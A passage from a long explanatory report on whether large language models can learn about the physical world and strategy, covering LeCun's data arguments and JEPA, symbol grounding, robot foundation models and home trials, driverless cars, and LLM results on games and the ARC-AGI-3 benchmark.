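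2 million bytes a second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds an hour = 115 terabytes.

LeCun concludes that text is far too narrow a source for learning about the world, since a small child takes in as much through the eyes alone. (The Chinese text gives 60,000 waking hours for a four-year-old, but four years contain only 35,000 hours.)

The result depends on a rough guess about how much data each optic nerve fibre carries. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version of the calculation, in which LeCun assumed ten bytes a second per fibre, which gave the child 50 times as much data as the biggest LLMs. The lower rate is more plausible, because Xie and Alanwar cite recordings from guinea pigs that, scaled up to a human eye, suggest about ten bits a second per fibre, or a little over one byte.

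A bigger problem is that bytes measure storage, not how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. Text is full of redundancy too. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 means that a good predictor can compress a token from three bytes, or 24 bits, to about 2.8 bits on average, so the 90 terabytes of text would shrink to roughly 10. Nobody has a comparable figure for the optic nerve. According to Le's notes, LeCun answers that a system needs redundancy to learn without labels. He is right that a system can only learn from patterns and that random noise has none, but this means the case for video rests on its patterns, which the byte totals do not measure.

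People who are blind from birth receive none of the 115 terabytes, yet they reason as well as anyone else. Xie and Alanwar review studies in which blind people's judgments of the shape, texture and size of animals largely agreed with those of sighted people. The two groups differed most on colour, but blind people still understood why objects have the colours they do. Their other senses deliver much less data than sight. A rough estimate from the 1980s puts touch at a million bits a second, or about 7 terabytes by the age of four, which is less than a tenth of the training text. A shortage of data is therefore probably not what holds LLMs back. A model trained only on text does, however, lack a blind child's chance to pick up a cup, drop it and hear it break.

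Developers now give models more than text. At the rate in *Current Limitations of LLMs*, 432 million tokens an hour, a video of everything a child sees in four years would come to about 7 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of LeCun's total for text. A large company could afford to train a model on that. The model might still not learn what a child learns, and LeCun has a more serious argument for why.

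### Predicting pixels or summaries

An LLM can express uncertainty about the next token by assigning a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. A program can't do the same for every possible picture, because even a black-and-white picture 16 pixels square has 2^256, or about 10^77, possible versions. It could output a single best guess instead, but if a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the guess with the smallest average squared error is two half-faded balls. LeCun adds that the current frame often lacks the information needed to predict the next one. For example, a picture of the corner of a room doesn't show whether someone is about to walk in.

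The number of possible futures is less of an obstacle to predicting video than it seems, because an LLM does not list every possible paragraph either. It picks one token at a time from a short list. Video generators likewise produce one possible future without listing the others, and their clips are sharp. LeCun's remaining objection is that predicting pixels is wasteful. A system that has to reproduce every leaf on a windy street devotes much of its capacity to leaves, when the important thing to predict is where the car is going. Experiments are needed to measure how much this waste limits performance.

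LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the next frame and leaves out the pixels. Bai (2026), in *LeMario*, built a small one that learned from the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Its training works roughly like this:

1. An encoder turns each frame of the game into a summary of 192 numbers.
2. A predictor takes the summaries of recent frames and the player's button presses, and guesses the summary of the next frame.
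3. The encoder summarises the real next frame.
4. The program measures the distance between the guess and the real summary, then adjusts both networks to reduce it.

If leaves move unpredictably, the encoder can reduce the error by omitting them from the summary. But it could also reduce the error to zero by giving every frame the same 192 numbers, which LeCun calls collapse. Designers can prevent this with an extra rule that forces the summaries of different frames to spread out evenly in all directions.

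The trained system can plan without further training. It encodes an image of the goal, runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor, and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun considers predicting the effects of one's own actions central to a world model.

### What world models have achieved so far

The best evidence for LeCun's view comes from a test that psychologists devised for babies, who look longer at events that seem impossible. In 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues at Meta showed models pairs of videos in which one broke the laws of physics, such as by having an object vanish behind a screen. They counted a video model as correct if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video, and they asked LLMs directly which video was impossible. A JEPA trained on ordinary video got 98% of the pairs in one set right, while a model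 that predicted pixels and LLMs that took in video did little better than chance. However, a few months later Meta released a harder set with more realistic scenes. People were nearly perfect on it, but the models Meta tried, including its own, were close to chance.

Predicting summaries has not made machines learn as quickly as children, either. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

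JEPAs are getting better at planning. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a success rate of 89.7% on tasks that involve contact between objects, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on longer tasks, up from 10.9%. Because these comparisons are with earlier JEPAs, they do not show an advantage over LLMs. Bai's system also struggled with distant goals. It predicted the game five steps ahead better than strong alternatives and steered Mario to within a few pixels of nearby goals, but it could not reliably get him over the first major obstacle. Bai concluded that the system had learned to predict the game but not how to make progress through it.

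AMI Labs has said little about what it will sell. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but also found current models brittle. World Labs, co-founded by Fei-Fei Li, instead generates three-dimensional scenes that users can explore. It has shown many demonstrations, but its commercial plans are also vague. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that these companies may be keeping quiet so that competitors cannot copy them.

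So far, the evidence for JEPA comes from small systems and narrow tests, while LLMs keep improving at visual tasks. The two could also be combined. Xie and Alanwar note that encoders trained without any language already match those trained on captions, and developers can connect such an encoder to an LLM as they did with CLIP. So even if LeCun is right about how machines should learn to see, LLMs may not be a dead end.

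### Symbol grounding

Another objection is that an LLM's words mean nothing to it, however well it predicts them. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines every word only with other Chinese words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the point to language models in 2020, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

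Fluent conversation cannot answer one version of the objection that language models do not understand the physical world, even though it seems to refute the general objection. Imagine a world that is the mirror image of ours, where most people write with what we would call the left hand but call it the right. Its books would match ours word for word, so training a model on text alone, however much, would give the same result in either world and could not establish which side is left. The science writer Martin Gardner discussed this puzzle in the 1960s as the Ozma problem. Physicists can define left by an experiment with radioactive cobalt, but the definition is useful only to someone who can carry out the experiment.

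William Merrill and colleagues proved a more general limit in 2021. If the same expression can have different values in different contexts, it can be impossible for any computer program to work out meanings from text alone.

How much this matters depends on how many such facts are missing. One labelled picture would show the model which side is left, and it could then apply everything it had learned about left and right to the real world. Text also conveys information about physical space. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple formula, applied to the numbers inside an LLM trained on text, could estimate the latitude and longitude of cities. Xie and Alanwar conclude that text contains the relations between concepts but not the perceptions behind them, so a model without sensors has to infer those perceptions, much as a blind person does with colour.

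Grounding is a serious problem for models trained only on text and a smaller one for models that also take in images. But a model that can link words to pictures may not use that link. In *KidVis*, models shown a picture of a five-legged cat often reported the usual four legs.

Some philosophers and roboticists think pictures are not enough and that intelligence requires a body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that it does not. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. LLMs show that prediction needs no grounding, but Ma and Narayanan argue that the other three do, because an agent can tell good results from bad ones, or causes from coincidences, only if something outside its symbols responds consistently to what it does. A computer can provide that response. They imagine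 an agent that earns money online by selling code fixes and small programs, learns which methods pay best, and asks a person for help only with things like website bot checks. LLM agents that run their own code already get this kind of feedback. It ties the word "crash" to real events for them, but may not do the same for words about physical events, such as "shatter".

Physical understanding is harder to fit into this argument. Ma and Narayanan reply that intelligence in general does not require it. That may be true by definition, but a model that is supposed to match every human skill would still need it. They also point out that programs have learned about gravity from images alone. LeCun, too, believes that babies learn a great deal by watching, since they can hardly grasp anything in their first three months. But he also describes eight-month-olds who repeatedly throw toys on the floor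 to see them fall, and who are fascinated by a helium balloon because it doesn't. A video may show just as many falling toys, but a baby can choose what to drop next to test a particular guess. Ma and Narayanan concede that learning without a body would be extremely inefficient by comparison, and that having one may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition.

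## Robots and physical skill

If a body is the only practical way to learn how objects behave, engineers can give a model one. They usually take a model trained on text and pictures and train it further on robot movements, which turns it into a vision-language-action model. Robots can now make beds and fold towels in homes they have never entered, but they are slow and often fail.

### From camera image to motor command

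*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a vision-language-action model that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The model has about 5 billion parameters. About 4 billion come from Gemma 3, an open Google model that takes in text and images, and 860 million form an "action expert", a smaller network that produces the robot's movements.

When someone tells a two-armed robot to fold a towel, the model receives the instruction, the position of every joint, and the current view and a few frames from the previous seconds from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist. Sometimes it also receives a picture, generated by another model, of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The action expert starts with 50 random movements and refines them in five passes into a smooth sequence. Most of the company's robots make 50 movements a second, so the sequence covers one second.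 The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, then switches to a new sequence based on newer images. A simple controller pushes each motor harder the further its joint is from the target position.

The random start matters because there is usually more than one good way to move. If half the people in the training data reach round the left side of a vase and half round the right, a model that outputs the average will hit the vase. Refining a random sequence lets the model settle on one side.

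The robot gets its links between words and objects from Gemma. These help with requests such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", which π0.7 followed better than earlier models did. But captions and web pages rarely record how hard to grip a glass or how cloth slides, so that knowledge has to come from robot data. Physical Intelligence tested how much each source contributed to an earlier model, π0.5. With familiar kinds of object, leaving out the web data lowered the success rate only from 83% to 82%. Leaving out recordings of other robots in other homes lowered the instruction-following rate from 86% to 66%. The web data mattered more for kinds of object missing from the robot data.

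### Why a towel is difficult

Six numbers are enough to describe a cup's position and orientation. A towel has no fixed shape, so even a coarse description, a grid of 20 by 20 points with three coordinates each, takes 1,200 numbers, and folds hide many of the points. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes a model from Figure that avoids calculating the towel's shape by going straight from camera images and an instruction to motor commands. The robot takes a towel from a pile, runs its thumb along an edge, pinches a corner and folds. If it picks up several towels at once, it puts the extra ones back. When a corner is hidden underneath, the robot has to move the towel to find it.

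People can feel whether they are holding one layer of cloth or two. A robot's camera often can't show this, because the fingers block the view. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes an early version of its robots that had only a basic sense of touch, which came from feeding the model measurements of the forces the robot applied. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version with touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms.

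A model that learns by imitation trains mostly on examples of people succeeding. After a slip, a towel may lie in a position that appeared in no demonstration, so the next movement is likely to be worse, and the errors build up. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested several models on a cheap robot arm, with 20 attempts at each task. The models moved a pen successfully in 70% to 95% of attempts but sorted objects by colour in at most 10%. In one recurring failure, the arm repeated the same motion in a loop.

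Developers can reduce this problem by training models on mistakes. Physical Intelligence labels each recording with the speed, the quality from 1 to 5 and any errors, and then always asks the finished model for quality 5 and no errors. This way, the model can learn from failed attempts without copying them. When Ai and colleagues removed either the labels or the recordings of robots' own attempts, the model did worse at doing laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

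Robots are also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which a Figure robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. An adult could probably do it in about a minute.

### Trials in unfamiliar homes

That video came from the most informative home trial so far. In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoid robots running a new model, Helix 2.5. The company had collected no data in these homes and did not adjust the model for them. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports the results.

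| Task | What counted as success | Successes in 140 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, bed covered | 94 | 67% |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 87 | 62% |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 | 40% |
| All tasks | | 237 of 420 | 56% |

According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, trials earned no credit for partial success and failed if a person had to step in for safety. If the robot's attempts at each towel were independent, a 62% chance of folding all four means it folded each one about 89% of the time. The same calculation gives about 94% for putting away each toy. Tidying may have had the lowest score simply because it had the most steps.

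Figure ran the trials itself, and the robot had already trained on all three chores. Only the homes and objects were new, so the results don't show that it could do a fourth chore on request, as a ten-year-old could.

Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and said that useful work needs reliability as well as generalisation. His company's robot had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. At that rate it would fold four in a row 96% of the time, though the garments and the test conditions differed from Figure's. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics entrepreneur, argued that a 44% failure rate proves that imitation learning does not generalise at all. That goes too far, because something general must have carried over from Helix 2.5's pretraining. A model with the same design and the same training in the three chores, but without that pretraining, succeeded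 in only 9% of trials. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind and that no test task made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data.

Helix 2.5 began with random parameters and learned from recordings of people's everyday activities, whereas the previous version, Helix 02, began as a pretrained vision-language model. The Helix 2.5 results therefore support pretraining, but they don't support the claim that LLMs are enough to match all human skills.

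π0.7 is closer to an LLM, and Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than its predecessors. It also folded T-shirts with a pair of longer, heavier arms for which the company had no laundry data, and did as well as expert operators who were controlling those arms remotely for the same task for the first time. That is a comparison with people working through a robot's grippers, so it says little about how the model compares with human hands.

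The wording of an instruction can greatly affect a robot's success rate. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, an early experiment with an air fryer succeeded 5% of the time, but 95% of the time after the researchers spent half an hour improving their explanation of the task.

Robots in workplaces still need human help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot running an earlier Physical Intelligence model worked by itself 92% of the time at a laundry business, or all but about five minutes of every hour. Another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence says remote staff step in when its robots need help.

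Google DeepMind has also moved from controlling robot arms to controlling entire humanoids with Gemini Robotics 2, though Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, noted that dexterity still lagged. Version 2.5 followed in November, and its stated aims included better dexterity and reliability, according to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

### LLMs at the controls

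The most direct evidence about LLMs comes from connecting ordinary ones to robots. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. After five iterations it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The model uses camera images to choose where the gripper should go, and conventional software calculates the joint angles.

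In trials described in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. When someone had it control a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot lasted five seconds because the model could not respond fast enough. The roboticist Xu Huazhe found that Astra could pick up chopsticks, turn them and hand them over, but could not stack boxes or fold clothes, as 母 reported in *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (2026).

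*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared Astra with conventional control software on a two-armed robot. In a test that required selecting the right object, Astra succeeded 90% of the time and the conventional software 30%. But each attempt cost about $5. When Astra could only choose between ready-made movements using written descriptions, it succeeded in just 25% of attempts at an easier test.

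These are small tests, and Toropov's employer sells AI training data. Still, 19 out of 20 is remarkable for a model with no extra training on robot data, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs learn nothing useful about physical space. The models fail mostly at tasks that need fast reactions or in which objects press against each other or change shape. A common proposal is to split the work, as Figure's first Helix did, between a slower LLM and a smaller model that controls the movements. That would still count as an LLM extended by known methods, provided the smaller model could learn the difficult movements.

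### Demonstrations and benchmark scores

Videos of robots are much more impressive than the trial results. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do, with cuts that hide slow or failed movements. He lists abilities to look for, such as finding an object in a crowded cupboard, handling floppy materials, and changing plans when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen. A robot also needs to know where a household keeps things and how its members like their meals, but many demonstrations require none of these abilities or this knowledge.

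*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows Google's general-purpose model controlling a four-legged robot that steps on the pedal of a rubbish bin and drops a can inside. The model first practised on a simulated copy of the bin. This shows that the task is possible, but without a count of attempts we can't tell how reliably the model does it.

Scores from simulated tests should also be read with care. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 1,952 successes in 2,000 trials on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, which leaves little room to measure further progress on that test. *RoboSeed* (2026) reran models on a different set of tasks. One model scored far below its official results, falling from 95 to 5 out of 100 for handing over a block and from 100 to 16 for lifting a pot, while another's scores hardly changed. The rerun did not reproduce the original conditions exactly, which may explain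 part of the drop. But a skill that disappears when someone else sets up the software is unlikely to work in an unfamiliar home.

### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need camera images paired with the motor commands that produced the next image, which the internet doesn't contain. The robot-control model π0.5 was trained on about 400 hours (less than 17 days) of such data from the kind of mobile robot used in its tests.

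Robots would need less data than the comparison implies if they could learn more from each hour of experience, as children do. But no robot has yet learned that efficiently, so companies are trying several ways to gather more data.

Simulation is the cheapest way to give robots practice. The part of Helix 02 that controls balance trained entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. If these run at normal speed, one hour gives 23 years of practice. The software randomly varies properties such as friction and weight so that the robot can handle the real world as one more variation. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the roboticist Joydeep Biswas credits simulated training and better hardware for humanoid footballers falling over less often. Simulated training has helped far less with handling cloth.

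*Teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely, records the right kind of data, but each hour of data requires a robot and an hour of a person's time. Hand-held grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. *RDT2* used them to collect more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations.

*Human video* is even easier to collect. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure planned to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film their chores. The company's collection, called Index, was growing by about 35 minutes of video every second in September 2026. At that pace it would reach 100,000 years of video in 48 years, or in under five if the pace rose tenfold. Video doesn't record forces, and people's hands differ from a robot's, but the jump from 9% to 56% suggests that much of what it does record is useful.

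Figure has also published a scaling curve. Its researchers trained models on one, two, four and eight units of Index data, keeping everything else the same. The error in predicting the robot's next action fell with each doubling of the data, and the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. Generalist AI had reported similar curves in 2025 for GEN-0, a model trained on about 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation.

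This is encouraging for optimists, but an eightfold range is tiny compared with the ranges behind the scaling laws for LLMs. A curve that levels off towards a floor has three constants, so it will always fit three points, and only the fourth point tested it. The curve also measures prediction error, which is a poor guide to when a particular skill will appear. Figure reported only two success rates in actual homes, one with Index and one without it. Further results with several times more data would show whether the success rate rises from 56% towards 90% or stays near half.

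### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, whose insect-like robots of the 1980s worked without central reasoning, thinks companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he noted that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and described an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took about four times as long, even though she could still see normally.

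Brooks argued that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades learning to record, store and play them back. Nobody can yet do this for touch. A video of someone tying a knot leaves out most of what guides their fingers, and he thinks no amount of video will supply it. But in a talk that same month, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025), he called the present a golden age for putting robots to work, thanks to cheap sensors, motors and computing power.

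Teleoperation is a partial answer to Brooks. People can fold a shirt through a robot with two-pronged grippers, watching by camera and feeling little or nothing, so the task doesn't require a sense of touch like ours. A model could learn to do it from the same images. This doesn't show that robots could do tasks that teleoperators can't, or that they could work quickly.

The measured failures partly support him. He would expect Astra's trouble with the puzzle piece, since the last few millimetres depend on contact. In *Beyond Which* (2026), a robot picked out the right block in 90% of attempts but inserted an object in only 55%. However, its insertion rate had been just 35% before the researchers improved the model's perception of shapes, and they added no touch sensors. Poor vision therefore caused some of the failures that might be blamed on a lack of touch.

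Better sensors would help most with the rest. Newman notes that some companies have fitted thousands of them into a robot fingertip, but none of these survive heavy use. This is a hardware limit that even a perfect LLM would face. Whether LLMs will plateau depends partly on whether a model with good hands could learn to use them, and nobody has had the hands or the recordings to find out.

### Driverless cars

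Driving is the only physical skill that machines have a long record of performing in an open environment. In 1995 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they worked the pedals. Google began its own project, now Waymo, in 2009. It opened a service without drivers to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon trip. The cars did not carry paying passengers on freeways at first, and Gwern's *‘robotics’ directory* dates the company's freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to 2025.

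Waymo's researchers found that over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same cities. That distance is too short to compare deaths alone. American drivers have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected over 56.7 million miles.

Unusual events still cause failures in driverless cars. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo's service also covers only chosen areas, and the cars can request advice from remote staff.

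Optimists can conclude from this that robots may seem stuck on a physical skill for years and then acquire it. But Waymo's cars use laser scanners, radar, detailed maps and years of engineering for this one job, so they are not simply LLMs applied to driving. Goldberg recommends a similar route for other robots, using conventional engineering to make them good enough for a narrow job and then collecting data from the working fleet to develop broader skills.

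Driving is easier for a robot than housework in some ways. A car has only a few controls and is supposed to avoid touching anything except the road, so cameras and scanners capture nearly all the information it needs. But mistakes in driving do much more harm. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability would make 100 mistakes. That would be intolerable in traffic, but a household might accept it if most of the mistakes were badly folded towels. Home robots could therefore go on sale with much lower reliability than self-driving cars needed, at least for chores away from stoves, stairs and small children.

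## Strategy and planning in unfamiliar situations

Strategy in business or politics is harder to practise than folding towels or playing chess. Results can take years, and other people change their goals, form alliances and react to what they expect a rival to do. A machine's success at a game like chess is therefore weak evidence that it could run a company. An unfamiliar game without instructions is a harder test, and during 2026 LLMs went from almost completely failing one such game to mastering it.

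### What AlphaGo and Cicero needed

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, combined neural networks with search. One network, trained on about 30 million positions from human games, proposed promising moves, and another estimated who was winning. The search followed the proposed moves several turns ahead and concentrated on those that led to good positions. The program also improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and learned from 4.9 million games it played against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

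Self-play suits Go because one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a strategy that no copy of the program can exploit is safe against anyone. This stops being true when several players can form alliances, because copies of a program may settle on habits that people don't share. In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players negotiate in private, reveal their moves simultaneously and may break any promise. Meta trained Cicero, its 2022 *Diplomacy* program, on records of about 40,000 games between people, including their messages. One part of Cicero predicted each player's moves, partly from the conversation so far, and chose its own. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

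Unlike AlphaGo, an ordinary LLM has no separate search algorithm, no network trained to judge positions, and no training from millions of practice games. It can partly compensate by writing out possible moves and replies as it reasons, but this is far slower than AlphaGo's search.

### LLMs at chess, negotiation and video games

In 2023 hobbyists found that one of OpenAI's models could play chess at about the level of a good club player (a rating of around 1,750) just by continuing the written record of a game. Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general-purpose models in August 2025, but Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, put its strength at only about 1,200. Specialised chess programs have ratings above 3,500. Both results are now old, and an LLM with a code tool could run one of those programs.

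There is less evidence on negotiation. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT held a competition in which people wrote instructions for LLM negotiators, which then bargained with one another about 180,000 times. Warm negotiators did better overall, as psychologists had found with people. But the LLMs faced only other LLMs, so the competition doesn't show how they would do against an experienced human negotiator trying to exploit them.

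LLMs have made more visible progress in long video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) lists several that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten, including *Pokémon FireRed*, which it played from images of the screen, and *Slay the Spire*, a card game that requires planning many battles ahead. Both games have many online guides. The model also won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which is better evidence of planning because the game came out after the model's training data ended, though it plays much like the original. These wins don't show how often the model loses.

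The harness matters in games that last for days. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own instructions while it plays. The harness had no tools designed for *Pokémon Red* or *Pokémon Emerald*, but the model still reached goals in the early and middle parts of the games.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, a computer scientist who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any amount of skill by supplying enough practice or built-in knowledge. AlphaGo Zero became extremely good at Go only after millions of games, and it had to start again to learn anything else. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and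 prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. If two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game and one needs a tenth of the practice, the faster learner is more intelligent by this definition.

In François Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, the solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid of each pair into the other. ARC-AGI-2 used harder rules. By late 2025 reasoning models had made rapid progress on both tests, but the ARC Prize Foundation suspects in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that some of this progress came from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In one case Gemini 3 received a grid of numbers and correctly named the colour that each number stands for in ARC puzzles, although nobody had told it that the grid came from one.

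The paper also argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to check answers, whereas people can reason about fields they know little about. To test this, the foundation built 135 small video games unlike any that already existed.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so the player can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Nothing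 moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

Members of the public tried the games first, with ten people per game. The foundation says people can solve every game, meaning only that at least two of the ten finished all its levels.

A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. If a good but not exceptional tester needed h moves for a level and the model needed a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a small bonus for beating the human figure. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises trial and error, so a model that needs ten times as many moves as the tester gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Here is an invented game with five levels, in which the model fails the last one:

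| Level | Human moves (h) | Model's moves (a) | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 5.53 |

The model's score for the game is 5.53/15, or 37%, and the final result is the average over all games. A player who completed every level with 1.4 times the human figure would score only about 51%, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a player finished half the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

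This score measures only one of the kinds of efficiency Chollet had in mind. A model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The score also isn't adjusted for how much text and how many other games the model learned from before the test.

### Scores from March to December 2026

When the test launched in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their attempts soon after the launch and found three common faults. First, the models often noticed what a key did without working out how that could help them win. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had seen both the rotation and the dipping by its sixth move but never combined them. Second, they mistook new games for old ones, such as *Breakout* or *Tetris*, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. Third,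 they could win a level by luck and learn the wrong lesson. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game while believing that a click teleported its character, and it never recovered in the second level, which depended on what the click really did.

The scores then rose quickly. The table combines the launch scores, the scores in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the 4 December results from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The adapter is software from the model's developer that changes what the model remembers between moves.

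| Month | Model | Standard harness | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in November. A separate contest required teams to publish their code and run it offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won that contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

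With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win, but now says it was wrong. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

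However, Astra is much more expensive than the human testers. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### The dispute over harnesses

Astra's score depended heavily on the harness because the two versions kept different amounts of its earlier work. OpenAI examined the standard harness in July and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only the moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 pictures at most. OpenAI's adapter keeps the private reasoning and, when the record grows too long, replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction.

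Supporters of the adapter say it reveals an ability the standard harness hides. The adapter contains no information about the games, and the human testers could also remember their thinking from a moment earlier. When OpenAI turned on the same two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move. Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the test but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them and the cost.

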